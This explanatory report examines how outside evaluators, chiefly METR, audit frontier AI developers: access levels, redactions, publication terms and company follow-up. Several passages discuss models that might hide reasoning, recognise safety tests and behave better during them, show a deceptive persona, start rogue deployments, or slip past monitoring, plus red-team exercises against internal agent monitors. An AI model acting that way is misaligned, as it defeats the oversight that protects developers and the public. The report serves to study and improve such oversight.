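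A state penalty can still harm a company beyond the amount it pays, because an official finding of deception would alarm customers and investors. Lawsuits may matter more, because a court can order a company to produce emails and logs that no safety law requires it to file. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces one such lawsuit, a class action under a Californian computer-fraud law over the Hugging Face attack.

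Employees can also disclose these records. Duball also describes a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack. A published framework would not have revealed this. California and Illinois protect certain employees who report serious dangers, but according to DLA Piper, the RAISE Act has no such protection.

### Federal bills and the White House accord

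No federal law in the United States requires developers to open their models or records to auditors. Two members of Congress, one from each party, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require large developers to hire auditors that the government licenses and oversees. This would address a weakness of the Illinois law, which has no licensing scheme. But President Trump opposes federal legislation, and Congress was at an impasse by the end of September 2026.

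The administration instead agreed on a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its four points centre on internal controls and independent audits, and a board committee at each company is supposed to review progress. Trump called it "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it.

On December 3, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* carries a Reuters report on the White House statement. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent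 board committee review its compliance.

Opinions of the accord depend on what people compare it with. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord is better than having no auditor, and it will apply a year before the Illinois audits begin. Although the promise was voluntary, a company that lied about hiring an auditor could also face a claim under ordinary consumer-protection law.

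But the deadlines don't cover what the auditors may see, which standard they will apply or who will read their reports. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31 with an auditor who starts the following summer, reads only the files the company selects and reports only to the company.

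## What one evaluator found with limited and with deep access

An auditor can learn a good deal from only the files a company selects, and METR's reviews give some idea of how much. According to the dates in METR's *Updates*, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. For the first four reviews, it worked mainly from documents and, in some cases, from the company's answers to its questions. The fifth review was part of an eleven-week study of the company itself. METR also tested the internal models of four companies in early 2026.

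| Published | Question | Documents and data | Staff and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Is the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low? | Unredacted report, a draft internal review of it, sample test data | Written answers and interviews |
| March 2026 | Is the same risk very low for Claude Opus 4.6? | Unredacted report and a draft internal review of it | Answers to questions |
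| May 2026 | Is the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research very low? | Some non-public material, part of it from earlier work | Answers to questions |
| May 2026 (Frontier Risk Report) | Could AI agents inside four companies slip out of their control? | Non-public evidence from each company | Internal models, with their raw reasoning |
| October 2026 | Is the risk from misaligned models low? | The internal risk report | None |
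| November 2026 | How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research? | Private risk report, benchmark scores of unreleased models, data on training, computing and staffing | About 15 interviews, but no use of unreleased models |

The reviews varied in the amount of work as well as in access. The November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR called the October 2026 review "relatively lightweight". The March review came out 29 days after the first version of the report it covers.

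### Reading the company's own argument

In the report that METR reviewed in October 2025, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible "sabotage risk". Anthropic used this term for the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine ways this might happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors.

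METR first asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that the argument seemed to depend on. It then asked how the company had checked that its monitors were accurate, what had happened with a "deceptive AI persona" that staff had noticed in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic answered some of these questions in writing and others on calls.

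With this kind of access, a reviewer can question the developer's argument, as METR did in its main disagreement with Anthropic. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so a model with dangerous goals would probably have revealed them in the reasoning it writes out before acting. Anthropic had seen little sign of such goals. METR replied that a simple thought, such as a suspicion of being tested, might never appear in the written reasoning, especially if training had put pressure on what the model wrote there, and it asked how much of that pressure there had been. The problem slightly lowered METR's confidence, but it still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

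The review also improved the report, because Anthropic fixed many of the issues METR had raised in an earlier draft of its review. That draft listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, a few of them new. METR also judged the evidence reasonably complete, meaning there were few places where a little more information could have changed its mind much.

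All of this assumes that Anthropic answered honestly. METR said at the time that its methods would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review. If Anthropic had overstated a monitor's accuracy, METR could have noticed only if the answer contradicted something else it had read.

In March 2026, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was also very low but not negligible. It was more critical of the argument this time and considered several supporting claims weak. Its biggest concern was that the model might recognise Anthropic's tests for bad behaviour as tests and behave better during them. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested they might have missed more. METR had received five passages missing from the public report (METR, 2026), but reading more of the report was unlikely to show how the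 model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

METR published separate reviews of the report Anthropic first sent and the revised version, and recommended that people read the first review. This is good practice because it lets readers see what the company wrote before outsiders commented.

Two months later, METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but rejected Anthropic's argument for that conclusion. Besides the weak survey and the miscounted answer, METR objected to Anthropic's focus on full automation. AI might speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it, and that could be dangerous too. METR recommended that the company report other evidence that would give earlier warning. It also cited its own previous research, which found that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to similar questions about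 AI's usefulness.

The March and May reviews covered the same model and relied on fairly similar access, and a reviewer can tell that a survey is too small without working inside the company. The harsher verdict in May probably had more to do with the quality of Anthropic's argument than with what METR was allowed to see.

It is harder to tell from documents whether a badly argued conclusion is still true. METR judged this partly by what had happened since the model's release. In March it wrote that weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 without a major incident had made it more confident, and its agreement in May rested partly on similar grounds. This evidence is sound, but nobody will have it for a model that a company uses only internally.

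The October 2026 review had the narrowest basis. Jurkovic and colleagues used only the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report, because METR had agreed to the review before the company announced wider access. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, and its comments changed none of METR's conclusions. METR reviewed the argument set out in eight numbered claims, part of which depends on a monitor catching a misbehaving model. With only the report, an evaluator can judge whether the argument would hold if the monitor performed as described, but can't check whether the monitor actually performed that way.

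In the public report, Anthropic acknowledges some of what such a reader would have to accept without being able to check. It lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which was METR's main concern in March.

### Testing the models and the monitors

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR relied much less on a company's own argument. It assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", running on a company's systems outside the company's control. METR says the assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026.

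METR asked what harmful actions the agents could take (means), why they might try (motive) and whether the company's safeguards would leave them room to do it (opportunity). It could test means partly by running the companies' internal models and reading their raw reasoning. It used the companies' non-public evidence to help assess motive and opportunity, and wrote a private report for each company. It also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI at work.

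According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the report, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make it very hard to shut down. The conclusion did not cover subtler ways AI might undermine human control, such as influencing the people who supervise it.

This finding is more useful than "we agree that the risk is low" because it describes what the agents could do and roughly where their abilities ended. METR could also compare four companies, but it depended on what each company was willing to share, and one month is not much time to understand four sets of safeguards.

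METR has tested safeguards in more depth in two smaller exercises. In March, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of internal agents. Later, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR reported in October that they had found a number of new weaknesses in OpenAI's system, which they examined as it was on and before July 21. According to a separate report on that exercise, linked in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI has fixed the weaknesses that affected its live systems, though METR has not verified this.

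Each of these exercises took three to six weeks of one person's time, far less than the autumn assessment at Anthropic. For checking a claim like "our monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent", they are probably a better use of an evaluator's time, because getting past the monitor even once shows something that months of interviews might not reveal.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The deep assessment ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided. The list included measurements from pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) and from reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's estimates of how much AI was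 speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

METR learned the date on which most Anthropic employees could first use each unreleased model. This was particularly useful because, as Brinsa explains, it puts internal models on the same timeline as public ones. Someone who watches only product launches may think progress has stalled when the company is already using its next model internally.

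METR got more access than it expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject, so the assessment did not make claims about that division any easier to verify.

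METR neither asked for nor received permission to use the unreleased models, whereas for the Frontier Risk Report it ran internal models at all four companies. Not using the models made sense for a question about the pace of progress, which depends on many models' scores and dates, but it meant that METR was analysing results that Anthropic had produced.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The assessment let METR examine a key claim in the August risk report, that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the comparison is between the current pace and the pace without AI's help.

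A factor of two matters to Anthropic because its safety policy uses it in a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to the summary of the July version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it sees, or expects to see, its models' overall capabilities improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI doing the research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

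The private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, though Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. METR's reading of one indicator was 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was right about this, because a company that measures something as 1.97 with large uncertainty has no good grounds for telling people whether the true value is above or below two, even if it suspects its estimate is a little high.

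METR then made its own estimate, using a slightly different comparison. It asked how much faster Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 than between March 2024 and October 2025, rather than how fast research would go without AI. It measured improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. If the best models gained 10 points a year in the first period and 19 in the second, for example, progress would be 1.9 times as fast.

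METR's main analysis did give 1.9, which means that Anthropic made almost two years' worth of its earlier progress in a single year. Other reasonable ways of doing the calculation gave quite different answers:

| Calculation | Current pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
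| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been a surprise |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Bot Mutiny and Lorica, 2026) gives the same ranges. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. Changing the assumptions about difficulty produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

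Those assumptions probably matter so much because the best models already get nearly everything right on many of Anthropic's benchmarks. When a score rises from 96% to 98%, somebody has to decide how much harder the last few tasks were.

The result also depends on the starting period. In the invented example, suppose Anthropic had been in a slow stretch and its normal rate was 13 points a year. The same 19 points would then be only about 1.5 times the normal rate. METR raised the possibility that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 had been unusually slow. When METR included models from all developers, the result fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

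Mowshowitz notes that anyone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump, with the release of Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. That is much harder to argue once the later internal models are included. Mowshowitz reports that adding them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

### How much of it was AI?

The pace could have increased for reasons other than AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, by October 2026. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and most of the evidence it found informative is not public.

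The distinction matters because Anthropic's original sentence was about AI's contribution alone. If METR's central numbers are right, the pace of progress rose to 1.9 times its old rate, and AI accounted for 80% of that 0.9 increase, or about 0.7. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. This estimate is rough because the causes may have reinforced one another, but it shows that "AI has not yet doubled our pace" and "our pace has about doubled" could both be true.

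The interviews provided some plausible explanations for the speed-up. One researcher said people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Staff were much more enthusiastic about their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The models plainly weren't improving 12 times faster, which is a reason to doubt the figure.

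But the two figures are consistent. Cotra attributes progress to more computing power and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If total growth doubles to four units while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, or three times as much as before. Cotra then assumes that finding better methods depends equally on researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, researchers' work must speed up by three squared, or nine times. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that the required speedup was four to nine times at first and is perhaps ten by now, because later discoveries take more work.

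This roughly matches the poll, but only on the assumption that researchers' work and computing matter equally. If researchers' work counted for 70% of the result, a speed-up of about five times would be enough, while at 30% it would have to be nearly 40 times. So the calculation shows that a large speed-up in researchers' work can produce a much smaller gain in the models, but it gives little reason to trust the number 12.

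METR's estimates don't establish that Anthropic's public claim was false. They describe the pace of progress in October, while the August report covered models up to mid-July, and they measure total progress rather than AI's contribution to it. In its separate review of the August report, METR said only that the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version, read the published evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold.

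Shortly before METR published, Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

### What the extra access bought

METR could have discovered the difference between the public and private wording, the most embarrassing part of this story, without spending eleven weeks at the company. It needed only the private report, and Anthropic had been giving it unredacted reports since 2025. An audit should probably start by comparing the public and private versions of a document, since that takes little effort.

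Deep access mattered more for explaining the acceleration. From the risk report alone, METR could hardly have ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, or judged how much of the acceleration came from AI. It reached those conclusions using internal data and conversations with the people who understood it. The assessment also addressed METR's complaint in May that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

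It also seems to have changed some minds. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and was surprised by the result. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and points out that people inside the companies had been saying much the same thing for some time. That is fair, but outsiders had good reason to discount companies' statements about how powerful their own technology was becoming, and less reason to discount METR's.

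Access did not remove the uncertainty, and no amount of access would have removed all of it, because Anthropic was uncertain too. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure about it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. METR could still show that the range of speedups the company considered plausible included values below and above a factor of two.

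After the Hugging Face attack, investigators tested OpenAI's records by tracing randomly chosen messages back to transcripts. METR did not test Anthropic's records this way. It based its findings on the company's benchmark scores and computing data. There is no sign that these were wrong, and many would have been hard to fake consistently. But if Anthropic had left a model out of the data, METR might not have known to ask for it.

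METR's conclusion about catastrophic risk hardly changed. With limited access, it agreed that the risk was low in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026, and it agreed again about the July models after the deep assessment. The limited reviews may have been good enough, but it is just as possible that the risk was low each time and even a poor method would have given the right answer. If so, the reviews can't show which kind of access would detect a dangerous model, because none of them examined one.

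The comparison is also a poor experiment because one organisation did all the work, mostly at one company, and the question changed each time. The models became more capable, METR gained experience, and Anthropic learned what METR would ask. Any of these changes might explain differences between the reviews.

The closest to a fair comparison of limited and deep access comes from two sections of the August risk report. METR reviewed the section on misalignment using only the internal report, and reviewed the section on automated research as part of the deep assessment. It published the two reviews 16 days apart. The comparison is still imperfect because the sections make different claims, and the pace of progress is easier to measure than whether a model has a hidden goal.

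METR could run a better test without much expense. It could give one team only the internal report and another team full access, ask both to judge the same claim, and have each write down its conclusion and confidence before they talk. If the first team found nearly everything that the second did, companies could avoid much of the work of giving evaluators full access. If it missed something important, evaluators would learn which documents, people or systems the second team had needed to find it.

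## Publishing the findings and acting on them

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR publicly agreed with Anthropic four times that a risk was low. Outsiders can judge how much to trust each conclusion only because METR also published what it had read, whom it had spoken to and where it disagreed. Without those details, they could not have distinguished a quick reading of one document from eleven weeks at the company.

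### What a reader needs to know

Suppose an evaluator checks the claim that a company's monitor reads at least 99% of agent sessions, and publishes only the sentence "we found the monitoring effective". A customer could do very little with that. The evaluator could instead publish details like these, which are invented:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | We checked sessions that staff ran in September on two of the company's four computing clusters |
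| Access given and refused | We read the monitoring logs and computing records and interviewed six engineers. The company refused to let us start test sessions |
| Evidence | We drew 300 sessions at random from the computing records. The monitor had read 291 |
| Uncertainty | The true share on those two clusters is probably between 94% and 98% |
| Payment | We took no fee but used $50,000 worth of the company's models for free |
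| Control of the text | The company could remove non-public facts. It removed two, and neither affects our conclusion |

A reader can now see that the 99% claim is probably false for the two clusters, and that nobody has checked the other two.

Evaluators should state at least the test's purpose, how they measured the result, which version and settings they tested, how uncertain the result is, and any conflicts of interest. The Canadian AI Safety Institute covers much of this in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance published on the website of its parent department, ISED.

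The guidance is particularly good on how to read a score. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better. Each model would have to answer a separate set of about 600 questions before a four-point gap became hard to attribute to chance. ISED also wants evaluators to disclose when an AI model graded the answers and how many grades a person checked, because an AI grader can make the same mistake throughout.

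Readers also need to know which kind of user the test represents. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, a typical user who asks once will almost certainly be refused, but someone who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting an answer.

ISED's guidance doesn't tell evaluators to list the access a company refused or to say who could change the text of their report, perhaps because ISED also wrote it for developers and government agencies. Both details matter a great deal when evaluators depend on a company's permission. Charnock and colleagues would also include any recommendations that the company has not yet addressed, and they want embedded evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every quarter.

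An evaluator's statement that it took no payment can also be incomplete. METR discloses on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and free use of them. It uses the models for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. This access is worth a lot of money to a nonprofit, and although it is far from a bribe, readers should know about it.

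Some details should not reach every reader. ISED distinguishes between the developer, trusted bodies such as governments, and the public. If an evaluator finds a command that hides an agent from the monitor, the developer needs the exact command, a government institute may need enough detail to look for the same weakness elsewhere, and the public needs to know that the monitor failed and how serious that was. Evaluators should also keep a large part of their test questions private, since a developer could train a model on synthetic questions based on the published ones.

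### Who can change the text

Companies that open their records usually want some control over what evaluators publish. METR worked under three arrangements in 2026:

| Arrangement | METR's work | What the company could do | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment (October) | Block the review or remove any part of it | Anthropic had this right and removed nothing |
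| Approval of evidence without control of the report | Frontier Risk Report on four companies (May) | Withhold any non-public fact about itself, or leave before approving any | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Right to redact, which the evaluator may disclose | Assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research (November) | Remove any non-public information | Anthropic had removed information, and which removals mattered |

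A company's veto over publication can mislead the public even when every published review is honest. If a company commissions ten reviews and blocks the three harshest, readers see seven mild ones, each with a truthful note that the company removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic's comments on the October review led only to minor changes, such as clearer wording. That is reassuring about the October review, but readers wouldn't know if another review had been blocked.

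The companies could not block publication of the Frontier Risk Report. METR sent them a draft a week beforehand only to notify them, and called this a meaningful improvement on earlier deals that had required it to submit certain reports for approval. But a company could have left silently, which could have kept its evidence from the public about as well as a veto.

METR also acknowledged pressure that isn't written into any contract. Because it depends on good relationships with the companies, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Omitting claims it can't defend is ordinary care, but avoiding comparisons is a bigger loss, because a customer choosing between four developers would want to know which one monitors its agents worst.

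METR says its policy of October 14, 2026 allows the evaluator to disclose whether a company used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. A year earlier, METR could not even publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist of assurances.

Anthropic announced wider access for METR the day after the policy. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reported in the Japanese headline that Anthropic had no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) opened with Anthropic's remaining right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. Both statements are accurate, but someone who saw only the first would have thought METR much more independent than someone who saw only the second.

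The misalignment review came out five days later but was still subject to the old veto. Every report therefore needs to state the terms that applied to it, because readers can't infer them from the evaluator's current policy.

A redaction notice also doesn't cover evidence that the company never put in its report, so readers can't tell from the notice how much is missing. Anthropic's February argument about automated research contained no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, but METR pointed out that the argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey.

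An evaluator who sees both the full and redacted versions of a company's report can at least judge whether the redactions were fair. METR did this for the report on Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), using four criteria.

### Most of the evidence, removed

Within a month, Anthropic had used its right to redact on METR's November assessment, removing a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

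One of the gaps is the analysis of what might slow the research down again. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. A critic who suspects that a shortage of computing power will soon slow progress can't see whether METR considered the right data. Brinsa reports that METR itself said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

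Still, there is a good case for the redactions. METR controlled its methods and conclusions and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, including one that made Anthropic's August wording look too reassuring. Publishing details that help everyone else speed up would also be self-defeating if the worry is that AI research is moving too fast. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer cuts but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

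But Cotra had argued in September that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment". Even if METR got everything right, other researchers could not learn from how it weighed the evidence, and a future evaluator could not repeat the work to see whether anything had changed.

Anthropic's reason justifies keeping the details from its competitors, but it is a much weaker reason for keeping them from everybody. A British parliamentary committee has been pressing this point, and on November 27 its chair, Liam Byrne, asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

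Byrne (2026) replied the same day that material could be withheld from publication and still be shown to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. Byrne is right about this distinction. A company might reasonably fear that politicians would leak the material, but it could let them read it in a reading room instead of sending a copy. In the United States, Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

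Two other remedies would involve fewer politicians. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, so it could let a second organisation with the right expertise read the same evidence and publish whether it agrees with METR. This would take little extra work because the company has already collected the material. Anthropic could also set a date for lifting each redaction, because details of how a company trained its models in 2026 will presumably be much less useful to a rival by 2028.

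### From a finding to a fix

Publishing findings doesn't by itself fix the problems they identify. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

Charnock and colleagues propose that each developer make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. The developer would then publish a follow-up report on which recommendations it will adopt and how, with regular progress updates. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Any particularly serious concerns that remained unresolved would then go to a government body.

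In the invented example, the monitor had missed nine of 300 sessions. Suppose all nine came from one team whose software bypasses the monitor. The follow-up might go like this, with deadlines chosen for illustration:

1. *On the day of the finding*, the company names an executive who has the authority to stop that team's agents. Someone who can only send the team reminders isn't enough.
2. *Within two weeks*, the executive replies in writing. The company may accept the finding or dispute it, but a dispute comes with evidence that the evaluator can check.
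3. *Within two months*, the company fixes the software. Until then, the team either stops running agents or has people watch them.
4. *After the fix*, the evaluator draws 300 new sessions from that team's computing records. If the monitor has read all of them, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of the team's sessions.
5. *If the company misses the deadline or fails the retest*, the matter goes to the board committee automatically, and to a regulator if the committee leaves it unresolved for another month.

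The retest in step 4 should sample sessions from the team that caused the problem. A sample from the whole company might include only a few of that team's sessions, so it could show no problem even if nobody had fixed anything. Companies and evaluators often skip the retest. For example, METR has not verified OpenAI's fixes to its monitoring.

Any confidentiality agreement an evaluator signs has to allow for step 5 before anyone knows what the evaluator will find. Otherwise, the evaluator may be unable to tell a regulator anything. Automatic escalation also means evaluators don't have to decide whether to report a company that they hope will invite them back.

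METR's criticism of Anthropic's argument about automated research is an example of a finding that evaluators later revisited. METR published the criticism on May 8, 2026, and its review of the August version of the argument followed on November 5. In those six months, a developer keeping to the usual pace of about 110 days between major releases would have brought out one or two new models.

### How often companies visibly respond

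The best evidence on follow-up comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Harvard research centre published on November 18, 2026. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers then narrowed these down:

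- 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.
- 179 of them met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
- For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

The researchers counted a response only if the company documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Only 25 findings received such a response. The researchers also looked for effects on policy and found them for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one involved binding action.

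The share of serious findings that led to a fix is probably higher than 14%, though nobody outside the companies can tell how much higher. The 86% with no documented response would include any weakness that a company fixed quietly or without crediting the evaluator. It would also include any finding that a company published a good argument against, because an argument isn't a mitigation. Companies may also have had little time to respond to reports from the summer of 2026.

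That is still a serious problem for the public, because a customer can't distinguish a silent fix from no fix, and an evaluator can't retest a fix without knowing that it exists. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. Casper worked on both this comparison and the proposal for embedded assessments, so their similar recommendations are unsurprising. A company that disputes the figures could easily improve them by publishing a list of findings with its response to each.

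### When an accurate report misleads

A company can also misuse a report by quoting it selectively. In March 2026, for example, METR (2026) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible", then described its doubts about the supporting claims and its reliance on weeks of uneventful public use. A company that quoted only the verdict would be accurate, but its customers would not learn that the verdict depended partly on evidence that didn't exist when the company released the model.

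The May review would be even easier to misuse, because it would be true to say "METR agrees that the risk is very low" even though the review's main finding was that Anthropic had not made its case.

Readers can also mistake a narrow review for general approval. If evaluators check the monitoring of two clusters, the company may say in a press release that its safety practices were "independently assessed", and a customer may assume this covers the chatbot it is about to buy. The less an evaluator publishes, the easier this mistake is to make. After the Gemini test in which Google could not see the questions, the evaluator, AVERI, gave its results to Google in confidence, according to MINT Research. That was reasonable for a trial of a new method, but if a company later cited such a test as evidence of safety, readers would not know whether the model did well.

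Evaluators can make selective quotation harder by putting the verdict and its main limit in the same sentence. For example, "the monitor read 97% of sessions on the two clusters we were allowed to check" is difficult to shorten without obvious omissions. A contract can also require the company to link to the full report whenever it mentions the review, and let the evaluator publicly correct a misleading quotation without asking permission. Unresolved findings should appear at the top of the next report, with the date the evaluator first raised them, so that a company can't hide an old problem by commissioning a new review of something else.
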